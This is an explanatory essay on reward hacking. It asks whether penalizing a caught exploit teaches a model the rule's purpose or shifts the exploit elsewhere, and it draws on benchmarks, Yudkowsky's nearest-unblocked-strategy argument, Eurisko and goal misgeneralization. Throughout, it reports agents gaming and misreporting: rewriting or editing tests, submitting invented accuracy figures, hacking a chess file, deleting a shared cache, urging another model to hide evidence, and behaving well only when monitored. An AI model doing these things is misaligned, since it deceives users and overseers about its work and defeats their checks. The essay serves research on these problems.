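# Does training an AI against known loopholes teach the rule's purpose or move the exploitation elsewhere?

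## What it means to train a model against a loophole

AI companies train their models partly by scoring what the models do, but a score rarely captures everything its author wanted. A loophole is the gap between what a rule or reward literally covers and what its author wanted. A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score through a loophole without doing the intended task. Developers who catch a model reward hacking usually train it against the particular behaviour they caught, called an exploit. It is unclear what the model learns from this correction.

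Suppose a developer gives a language model some faulty code and a set of automated tests, which run the code and check its output, and asks the model to make the tests pass. The bug is hard to find, and instead of fixing it, the model rewrites the tests so that they pass no matter what the code does. The model's developers notice and start deducting points in training whenever a model overwrites a test file. What will the model do the next time it meets a bug it can't fix?

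A model penalized for overwriting a test file might keep trying, admit that it failed, or leave the file alone and change something next to it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents (models that run commands and edit files on their own), lists several things an agent could change, including the fixtures (prepared data that tests run on), the stored expected outputs, and the settings that skip a test altogether. An agent can also write code that recognizes the inputs in the visible tests and returns the expected answers. A penalty only for overwriting test files would miss most of this. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) set programming problems in which an agent could easily hardcode answers or edit the test files, and they observed explicit reward hacking by two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

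It is easy to write a rule against overwriting a test, but other behaviour is harder to define. If an agent runs two of a project's ten tests and reports that "every test I ran passed", the statement is true but misleads the user. An agent can also follow a request literally and defeat its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests. The agent was asked to free up space in a build cache, a store of compiled files that several teams share, and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Agents can also cause harm through a user, a tool or a second system. When METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it learned from OpenAI of incidents that included attempts to instruct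 another running copy of a model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A rule that only prohibits a model from concealing evidence itself would not literally cover those attempts.

### How the training works

A language model starts out by learning to predict text. Developers then train it further, mostly in two ways.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make it more likely to produce a set of example responses. To train a model not to overwrite tests this way, a developer would collect bugs that are likely to lead a model to cheat and pair each one with a good answer, either a real fix or a plain statement that the bug is still there. These examples give the model a pattern to imitate, but they don't include the reason an answer is good unless somebody writes it in.

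Reinforcement learning works from the model's own attempts. The model tries a task many times, a scorer grades each attempt, and the training update makes the better-scored attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The scorer can be a program that runs tests, a model that predicts which answers people prefer, or another AI acting as judge. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, treat all of these as stand-ins for something that developers cannot score directly. They write r\*(x, y) for the true value of a response y to a prompt x, and r̃(x, y) for the score that training actually uses. The difference is the "proxy gap":

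Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

In the coding case, let r̃ be 1 when the tests pass and r\* be 1 when the bug is gone. Overwriting the tests gives r̃ = 1 and r\* = 0. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards responses that raise r̃ while lowering r\*.

A penalty is an attempt to correct r̃. A monitor, which may be a program, a second model or a reading of the model's internal activity, flags the attempts it recognizes as exploits, and training deducts points for them. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point and the penalty is 2 points. An attempt that overwrites the tests then scores −1, an honest failure scores 0 and a working repair scores 1. An attempt that edits the expected outputs, which this monitor doesn't detect, also scores 1, so the update reinforces it just as it reinforces the repair. If the model never tries editing the expected outputs during training,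 the scores provide no direct information about that exploit. Whether the model uses it later depends on how broadly it generalizes what it learned about test files.

Researchers look for that generalization with held-out tests, which cover situations not used in training. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea within a single programming project. It gives an agent a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately, and it holds back other tests that combine the features as a real user would. An agent that built what the specification describes should pass both sets, so the gap between the two pass rates serves as a measure of reward hacking. Every leading agent evaluated passed all or nearly all of the visible tests, but the gap persisted and was larger for smaller models. Held-out tests don't catch everything, and in some settings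 they add little. Gabor and colleagues found that they improved detection only minimally, and that a language model judging the agent's work did better.

### Three outcomes, and the results that tell them apart

Imagine that the model in the coding case overwrote tests on 40% of hard bugs before the penalty, and does so on 2% afterwards.

The model may have learned the rule's purpose, which is to keep test results reliable for people who use them to find out whether code works. It may instead have switched to what writers on AI safety call the nearest unblocked strategy, the option most like the forbidden one that still serves the same end. Or it may still use the original exploit, but only where it predicts no penalty. A developer who reruns the test that exposed the original fault will see 2% in each case, because training directly targeted that behaviour in that setting.

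To separate them, a researcher has to measure other things, before and after training:

| Outcome | Penalized case | Near variants | Distant cases | Same cases, no sign of a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns the purpose | Falls | Fall | Fall | Still low |
| Exploitation relocates | Falls | Unchanged or higher | Mostly unchanged | Old exploit low, variants as before |
| The exploit survives where the model expects no penalty | Falls | Fall if they look monitored | Fall if they look monitored | High |

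Near variants involve fixtures, expected outputs and skipped tests. Judging how the penalty affected them requires a measurement from before training. Suppose the model edited expected outputs on 5% of hard bugs before the penalty. If that rate rises to 35%, the model has swapped one exploit for another and the penalty has achieved very little. If it stays at 5%, the penalty removed one exploit and taught nothing beyond it. Both results count as relocation because the unpenalized exploit continues, but a developer would much prefer the second.

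Distant cases share the rule's purpose but almost none of its surface features. The misleading test report and the deleted cache file are examples, and so is cheating at a game. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research instructed OpenAI's o3 to win against a chess engine it could not beat. o3 edited the file that stored the board, and it hacked the environment in some way in 88% of its runs. A model that had learned why it should not rewrite tests ought to leave the chessboard file alone too. A model can also fall between the rows of the table. It might stop tampering with anything that tests depend on but still write misleading reports, in which case it has learned a rule that covers more than the developers penalized but less than they wanted.

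To detect an exploit that a model still uses when it seems to be unmonitored, researchers need matched pairs of tests. Each pair presents the same task with and without signs of monitoring, so that only the prospect of a penalty differs. Near variants and distant cases are not enough on their own, because a model with enough evaluation awareness (recognition that it is probably in a test) may behave well on all of them. Researchers also need to record how often the model completes the task honestly, because a model that gives up on every hard bug would have an exploit rate of zero even if it had not learned what tests are for.

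### How common exploits remain

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison across models. It ran 13 models as agents on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each job has an honest solution and some naturally occurring shortcuts. The grader recomputes the right answers on hidden data, and a separate set of rules checks the activity log for exploits, so a run can be correct and still count as an exploit. In one job, an agent had to train a small statistical model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, inferred that it never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty file.

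R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate of the 13 models, 13.9% (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 18.5%). DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 0.6% (0.1% to 2.6%). The two share an architecture and the same initial training on text, but V3's later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight into reinforcement learning. The difference suggests that reinforcement learning may increase exploitation, but Thaman calls the comparison observational because the rest of the later training also differed. I would put less weight on the finer breakdown than on this overall difference.

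Each family of jobs has ten instances of six steps, which means a single exploit should register as more than 1%. But the paper lists V3 at 0.4% on one family, so those smaller figures cannot be plain counts.

Two other results from the benchmark help interpret a low exploit rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks. On harder versions, which had more data, more decoys and tighter time limits but the same shortcuts, their exploit rates were 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither increase is statistically significant on its own, but the rate rose for all 13 models, reaching 22.3% for R1-Zero. Making the honest work longer was enough to bring out exploits. Thaman also ran the tasks in a hardened environment that put grading files out of reach and verified each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in task success. The models had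 not changed, so a falling exploit rate may only mean that somebody closed the loophole.

All such rates are probably too low, because a monitor detects only what it is designed to detect. For this reason, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports its figures as lower bounds. It exposes solutions and tests to agents and records whether they open them.

The models in Thaman's comparison are about a year old or more, and cheating rates vary even more widely among newer ones. In December 2026 Gray Swan listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as cheating in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, while Faisal gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same test. Rates also depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on that one, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety covered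 in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round.

Cheating has become frequent enough to spoil measurements of ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. The model had, for example, packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The estimate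 depends on what one does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was overt, because developers can catch obvious faults. It would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection. METR adds that ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a conventional pre-release evaluation does not provide.

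## The argument that a blocked strategy gives way to its nearest neighbour

A developer can remove a model's visible faults by penalizing each exploit as it turns up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Nearest unblocked strategy* that this tends to fail in a predictable way. The piece is an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment.

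His argument concerns an agent that gives a score, U, to every option it can think of and picks the option with the highest score. Suppose that option, X, is something its developers don't want. They add a penalty, P, to exclude X, and the agent now picks whatever maximizes U − P. An option X′ that closely resembles X probably scored well for the same reasons. If the penalty doesn't cover X′, the agent may well pick it instead.

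In the coding case, the numbers might look like this:

| Option | U | P | U − P |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: overwrite the test file | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| X′: edit the stored expected outputs | 9.8 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Intended act: repair the bug | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The agent switches from X to X′ and gives up only 0.2 points. Raising the penalty to 500 would make no difference, because it would still apply only to X. Penalizing X′ too would lead the agent to choose the repair, but only if no other bad option scores above 7. The developers therefore have to find every bad option that scores above 7.

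The penalty can also appear to work for a while. An agent that hasn't yet found X′, editing the expected outputs, will choose the repair, and its developers may conclude that the problem is fixed. The exploitation resumes when the agent becomes capable enough to find X′.

### An AI told to produce happiness

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organizes files, tells funny jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Its encouraged programmers improve it and give it more computing power, and it begins to consider options that were previously beyond it. Each time it settles on a bad one, they add a penalty:

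| The AI's plan | The programmers' response |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | Deduct 100 points for any event classed as the AI giving humans heroin |
| Give them cocaine | Penalize the other drugs on the prohibited list |
| Invent a happiness drug that isn't on the list | Penalize the AI for forcibly giving anyone a psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate machine to give people heroin | Extend the penalty to machines in general |
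| Pay humans to give people heroin | Penalize anyone giving such drugs without consent, with an exception for the better parts of psychiatric hospitals |
| Run advertisements persuading people to take heroin voluntarily | Penalize AIs for persuading humans to use drugs |
| Alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates, then look after their bodies | None, because the AI can now resist editing |

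Between the last two plans, the AI goes back to helping landladies, and all seems well. It finds the last plan only after it has become too capable for the programmers to change it if it resists.

The programmers in the story work under favourable conditions. They discover each plan before the AI carries it out, and until the end the AI neither deceives them nor stops them from editing its goal. Each patch works on the events it covers, but the programmers leave the goal of maximizing happiness in place, and each new plan serves that goal almost as well as the last. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the ending might not be fatal if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and never hid anything from them, though he wouldn't want to rely on that.

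### When the argument applies

The first of Arbital's three preconditions is that the agent must choose actions by their consequences, or run some other search that can find a similar X′ when X is blocked. An agent that overwrites tests to make them pass has a reason to look for another way to make them pass, while one that overwrites them purely out of habit has no such reason.

The second precondition is a domain too rich for anyone to list every relevant neighbour of X. Tic-tac-toe fails this condition. If a programmer forbids an agent to play in the centre, the programmer can check that none of the other eight squares does the same strategic job. Nobody can check every chemical or trick that would do the same job as heroin. Software is closer to the heroin case, since an agent has many ways to make a test pass without fixing anything.

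Third, the developers must lack a complete specification of what they value. Chess is a complex domain, but a program can identify exactly which final positions count as wins, so its programmers don't need an endless series of patches to define the goal. They may still need patches if the program pursues the win badly. Yudkowsky imagines a very early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that move, the program might move the queen to the left edge for the same reason. The goal is already exact in this case, but the ban doesn't fix the fault in how the program chooses moves.

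People who obey only the letter of a law seem to meet all three preconditions. They look for profitable actions, the economy offers many options, and no statute states everything lawmakers wanted. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, these people often switch to one just outside the law's wording. Yudkowsky restricts the claim to people who expect no legal or social penalty for violating the spirit of the law, and he calls humans a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms. He cites no particular law, so the example illustrates a familiar pattern but doesn't establish how common it is.

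### Eurisko and the changing rules of a wargame

Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that found new loopholes after people closed the old ones. Lenat built Eurisko at Stanford to discover its own rules of thumb. In 1981 he applied it to Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame with over a hundred pages of rules, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic ships. Eurisko varied the designs, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules.

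Most entrants in that year's national tournament brought about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and fitted with many small weapons, and it won. The fleet also included a tiny ship so agile that ordinary warships could not hit it. If the battle went badly, that ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and then the battle could effectively start again.

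The organizers changed the rules for 1982. *TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982) drafts changes that include abolishing repairs and making a natural roll of 12 always hit a fighter. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) mentions two other Eurisko tactics that prompted changes. Eurisko had designed fighters that flew to the battle themselves instead of travelling on a carrier. It also used warships as fuel tenders, the supply ships that had to stay behind the lines, so that these warships could trade places with damaged ships at the front. According to Lenat, the new rules introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. One new loophole rewarded a fleet for sinking its own damaged ships, which would otherwise have reduced the whole fleet's agility.

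Eurisko won again in 1982. Lenat told Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, that the organizers had announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. He also said they told him they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

The Eurisko case supports the idea that a search will find another loophole if its aim stays the same, but it gives less support to the claim that the new loophole will be the nearest one. Most ships in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour, the opposite of the ships that won in 1981. Eurisko had kept some general rules of thumb, including one that favoured designs that were almost, but not quite, extreme, and it applied them to the new rules. A developer who tests only close variants of a penalized exploit could miss a replacement this different.

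Housman's draft contains a closer match to Yudkowsky's pattern. Many human players were trying to use robot pilots to get around a limit on the number of pilots, and Housman suggested making the rule against robots more specific.

Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results after about every 12 hours of running time, removing any of its rules he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the first win and Eurisko with 40%. He also welcomed loopholes, because his goal was to win the tournament. When the organizers changed the rules, Eurisko kept searching for winning fleets, and nobody tried to teach it the spirit of the game.

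Lenat did want to stop one exploit, which affected Eurisko's own scoring system. The program rated the worth of its rules of thumb, and one of the first rules it created soon had nearly the highest possible rating. The rule did nothing useful, but it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Lenat found this kind of exploit hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it, which closed the loophole without changing how Eurisko searched.

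### Does the criterion stay fixed?

The main objection to Yudkowsky's argument is that it holds U fixed. In his example, the programmers subtract a penalty and leave the rest of the AI's goal unchanged, so whatever made X attractive still makes X′ attractive. Each training update to a neural network, however, changes parameters that the model uses for all its choices. An update that makes the model less inclined to overwrite test files could also make it less inclined to edit expected outputs, even if no monitor ever flagged such an edit.

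The earlier numbers can show how much this matters. Treat U as the strength of the model's inclination towards each option. Suppose training reduces its inclination towards X by 5 points, and a fraction g of that reduction carries over to X′. The model will prefer the repair to X′ when

9.8 − 5g < 7

which means that g must be greater than 0.56. If training reduced the inclination towards X by 20 points, g would only have to exceed 0.14. A stronger correction can therefore help here, whereas a bigger penalty achieved nothing when U was fixed. It could also do damage: if the reduction carried over to the repair, the model might stop attempting hard bugs. Real models don't keep a neat list of scores like this, but the calculation shows what the two sides disagree about, which is how far a correction spreads.

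Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a related objection in the comments on Arbital. He doubted that anyone would build a system to maximize one thing minus an improvised penalty for bad solutions, because that design looked "totally doomed". He took the argument as a reason to avoid giving AI systems explicitly defined goals. Yudkowsky suggested that their underlying disagreement was over whether advanced agents would search a rich space of options for the best one. He expected that they would, even the agents Christiano had in mind, which act on what an overseer would approve of.

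Reinforcement learning with penalties partly fits both pictures. The score often adds points for passing the tests and subtracts points for flagged exploits, which is the form Christiano dismissed. But training uses this score to adjust the model, and the model need not adopt it as a goal. The first precondition is therefore harder to establish for a language model than for Yudkowsky's imagined AI. A model may overwrite tests because it is searching for anything that makes them pass, because training reinforced that one behaviour, or for both reasons.

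Yudkowsky's argument can still hold despite the objection if training changes the model's behavior only in cases similar to the penalized ones. Suppose every attempt the monitor flagged involved overwriting a test file. The model could learn to leave test files alone, or to leave alone everything the tests depend on, and both lessons would avoid the penalties equally well. If it learns the narrower lesson and still looks for ways to make tests pass, it will behave much as if someone had subtracted P from a fixed U, like the chess program that moves its queen to the other edge of the board.

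*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* applies similar reasoning to training against deceptive thoughts. Developers want to avoid being deceived, but a model can deceive them without trying to. The piece suggests training that specifies the model's goals much more strongly, which amounts to changing U.

Yudkowsky doubts that labelled examples of bad behaviour are enough to teach the broader lesson. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it describes is very complicated. He thinks the same is true of "low-value", so a few labelled examples will leave many kinds of bad option unmarked. Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* is more hopeful, and proposes that an AI infer the general restriction behind a list of patches. Reasoning about U alone can't settle which view is right, because how far a correction spreads depends on the model and how its developers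 train it.

### Permitting good strategies instead of forbidding bad ones

Yudkowsky's remedy is to have the agent choose from strategies its developers have actively approved, instead of from everything it can think of except what they have banned. If they haven't approved overwriting tests or editing expected outputs, they don't have to anticipate either one.

A list of exact actions would be useless on a new task, so the agent has to generalize a little from the approved examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* uses a guessing game to explain how this might work. Someone has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits those answers, but it also admits −1 and 9^999, which are nothing like the examples. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated and admits only three new numbers,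 7, 11 and 17. A list of the four confirmed numbers would admit nothing new. The agent should look for a rule that is fairly simple but admits as few cases as possible.

The developers of an AI that has to make a burrito could show it one poisoned with botulinum and label it bad, but the AI might not learn to avoid ricin, and after seeing both it might not learn to avoid radioactive iodine. They could instead show it five ordinary burritos without poison and have it make similar ones. The AI would also stay close to the usual method, buying ingredients from a shop and cooking them rather than assembling a burrito with nanomachines.

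This caution can also rule out good options. In the earlier example, suppose a second honest repair scores 8, but the developers never thought to approve it. The agent will settle for the repair that scores 7. Arbital suggests that an agent could flag an unusual step and ask its user to check it. This would recover some of the lost value, but it would take up the user's time and depend on the user noticing anything wrong. Even so, an omission from a permitted list is usually less dangerous than one from a forbidden list, which may let an exploit through.

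A list of permitted actions can have loopholes of its own. Arbital warns that a powerful search might find a dangerous option among those that count as conservative. A developer could, for instance, let a coding agent edit a program's source code but not its tests, fixtures or settings. That would prevent a good deal of tampering, but it would also stop the agent from correcting a faulty test. The agent could still hardcode the expected answers in the source code.

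## Which rule a set of penalties teaches

A developer's growing list of banned exploits carries some information about what the developer wants. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes that an AI should treat each ban, or patch, as an example and work out the rule behind all of them.

Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that rushes through its job and knocks over a white vase. Its owners add a patch, "don't break any white vases", and on the next run the robot breaks a blue one. They ban blue vases, then red ones, then mauve-turquoise ones, and eventually black vases with cloisonné enamel. A robot that looked for what these patches have in common could stop breaking vases. He points out that even the first patch takes some learning, because the robot has to apply it at all times, in all locations and in all lighting.

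The vases differ only in colour. Armstrong would also like an AI to learn from patches that have far less in common, such as don't break vases, don't vacuum the cat, don't use bleach on paintings, and don't obey a human's orders when the human is drunk. He hopes that enough of these patches might let it infer something as remote as "Don't imprison small children." Vases, cats, paintings and children don't belong to one category of object, so the AI would have to grasp that the patches protect things people care about. Armstrong leaves open whether this can work. He also worries that the AI might learn "Manipulate the human" instead, since an AI that talked its owners out of complaining would receive no more patches.

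One reader thought the vase example underrated the learner. If a child breaks a white vase while sweeping the shop and his grandfather yells at him, the child doesn't conclude that breaking the other stock is allowed. But the child already knows a good deal about shops and about his grandfather, which the penalty alone doesn't teach.

### Many rules fit the same penalties

Under Bayes' rule, what a learner concludes from feedback depends heavily on its starting assumptions. The learner gives each candidate rule a starting probability, called a prior. It multiplies each prior by how likely the observed feedback would be if that rule were the right one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

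Suppose the robot considers only three rules: "no white vases", "no vases", and "no vases when the supervisor will notice". Suppose also that the supervisor never penalizes a permitted act, but mistakenly fails to penalize one in ten forbidden acts.

| Candidate rule | Prior | After a penalty for a blue vase | After ten more penalties for noticed breakages | After one rewarded, unnoticed breakage |
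|---|---|---|---|---|
| No white vases | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No vases | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| No vases when the supervisor will notice | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.88 |

The rule "no white vases" permits breaking a blue vase, so a single penalty for breaking a blue one eliminates that rule. This is the kind of progress Armstrong hoped for. The next ten penalties don't help distinguish between the two remaining rules, because both forbid every breakage that the supervisor notices. However many such penalties follow, the two rules keep their prior odds of 4 to 3.

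Then the robot breaks a vase behind a sofa, and the supervisor sees a clean room and gives it full marks. If the rule were "no vases", the robot would expect that score only one time in ten. If the rule covered only what the supervisor notices, it would expect full marks every time. The odds of the first rule against the second become 0.4 to 3, so the robot is now 88% confident in the second, unintended rule.

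A cleverer robot might reason that the supervisor hadn't seen the vase and would have given full marks under either rule, so the odds would stay at 4 to 3. Reinforcement learning doesn't make this correction, because the update also reinforces attempts that scored well only because a monitor missed something.

The prior here stands for everything that makes training more likely to produce one rule than another, such as the network's design and what it learned before. A neural network doesn't keep an actual table of rules and probabilities.

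### Do learners prefer simple rules?

A few patches might be enough if training favours broad rules from the start. A commenter on Armstrong's post, tristanm, argues that it does. Neural networks often generalize well even when they are large enough to memorize every training example. According to tristanm, this is because models that memorize tend to be more complex than models that generalize. Training changes the parameters in small steps, so it has further to go to reach a complex model. By this argument, training would tend to favour "no vases" over a long list of colours because it is the simpler rule.

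The argument also bears on the nearest unblocked strategy. If training produces a fairly smooth function from acts to scores, similar acts receive similar scores, so editing the expected outputs would get a low score because it resembles overwriting the tests. Yudkowsky relied on the same resemblance to predict that the agent would switch from one to the other. But tristanm wasn't sure that any of this would still hold once limits on a model's size and training no longer mattered.

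A commenter in the same discussion accepts the argument when the unwanted rule is the more complicated one, as with the white vases, but says it "fails terribly" when the unwanted rule is the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "do what gets the button pressed" may be the simplest rule that fits the rewards, and an AI that learned it would have a reason to take control of the button. A later commenter, apparently Armstrong, agrees and adds that he no longer really agrees with the post, but gives no details.

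The objection is strongest against Armstrong's ambitious version, in which patches about cats, paintings and drunk owners are supposed to force the AI towards a broad rule about what people value. That rule gets harder to state as the patches become more varied, while "avoid whatever makes the owners add a patch" stays the same length. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised a related problem in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (listed under 2018 in ML Anthology). Inferring people's goals from their behaviour also requires an assumption about how well they pursue those goals, and the simplest combination that fits the behaviour may be absurd.

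Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate when a simple rule will win. They model a learner that looks for the shortest full description of its training data. For a rule p and N training examples, it minimizes

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's predictions. A simple shortcut wins while N is small. The more complex rule takes over when

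N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

Suppose the shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and the intended rule takes 50. Each time they disagree on an example, the shortcut incurs a 6-bit penalty and the intended rule incurs none. Five disagreements make up the 30-bit difference, so on average the learner switches to the intended rule after 50 examples if the two disagree on one in ten, and after 5,000 if they disagree on one in a thousand. It never switches if they always agree.

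Too much data can cause a different problem. "No vases when the supervisor will notice" takes more bits to state than "no vases", because it requires some account of what the supervisor can see, so a bias towards simplicity counts against it at first. But if unnoticed breakages keep earning full marks, the longer rule predicts the scores better, and with enough examples this outweighs the extra bits. This is why Marty and colleagues call simplicity bias "a double-edged sword". In their tests, networks judged handwritten digits, with colours and watermarks as misleading clues, and changed which features they relied on roughly as the theory predicts. Those networks are very different from a language model, whose earlier training may let it state some complicated ideas in very few bits.

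### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

The robot learned the wrong rule partly because its supervisor rewarded a breakage. A model can also learn the wrong goal from rewards that contain no mistakes, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

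The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

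A few examples in a language model's prompt can be ambiguous in the same way. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) prompted the Gopher model with ten short dialogues in which a computer asks for the missing values in an expression such as x + y − 3 and then works out the answer. Every expression had exactly two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has none, the model responded "What's 6?" The examples were correct, but they fitted both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question before you answer".

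Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome in such cases to chance and to the built-in leanings of the model and its training. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) measured how much chance can matter by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line under identical conditions except for the random seed, which determines an agent's starting parameters and the mazes it trains on. When the agents had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem.

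Colour was most of the explanation. A screen makes yellow from red and green light, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking for either. An agent that relied on green would head for the green line, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it had learned to value lines. A developer who sees a model leave the fixtures alone after a penalty for overwriting tests could be similarly wrong about why. The seed also occasionally produced an agent with odd preferences. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well, and developers are not going to retrain a leading language model 512 times to look for such cases.

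### How far a narrow lesson spreads in language models

In recent experiments on language models, researchers have mostly taught a bad habit instead of correcting one. A model fine-tuned on insecure code or bad medical advice may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. This effect looks like evidence that models readily learn one broad rule, in this case a bad one.

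In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a more uneven effect, with fine-tuned models tending to give less harmful answers the further a prompt was from the training data. They took 822 ordinary user prompts that a model could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt was from the centre of the training prompts in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, another model scored the answers for harmfulness. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That is a strong relationship, but it comes from the best-performing layer of each model and from scores that agreed only moderately with human ratings.

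The format of the examples mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Changing the format shouldn't have had such a large effect on a model that had learned a general rule such as "be harmful".

If corrections behave the same way, the fraction g of a correction that carries over to another exploit will be smaller the less that exploit resembles the penalized one. A penalty for overwriting tests might then also discourage tampering with the test fixtures, but not misleading the user in a report. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues didn't penalize anything. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds some support for the role of priors. It found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could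 predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward.

Corrections can also appear to spread because of a superficial feature of the examples, such as their length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) made models misaligned and then fine-tuned them on good examples, a handful of which seemed to undo the damage almost immediately. Most of the effect came from a difference in response length. With that difference removed, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. The corrective examples had been as consistent with a rule about response length as with a rule against harmful answers.

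### Cases where the rules predict different acts

More penalties help only if they come from situations in which the candidate rules disagree. Here is how three possible lessons from the coding penalty would play out:

| Situation | "Never edit test files" | "Keep test results reliable" | "Avoid what the monitor flags" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could overwrite a test, and the monitor would flag it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
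| The agent could edit the expected outputs, which the monitor ignores | May edit them | Leaves them | May edit them |
| The user asks the agent to correct a faulty test | Refuses | Corrects it | Refuses if the monitor would flag the edit |
| The agent could overwrite a test with the monitor off | Leaves it | Leaves it | May overwrite it |

A developer would naturally train on the situation in the top row, but it doesn't distinguish between any of the three rules. The faulty test is useful because the rule's purpose permits something that its wording forbids. A set of examples containing only prohibitions would leave out this case.

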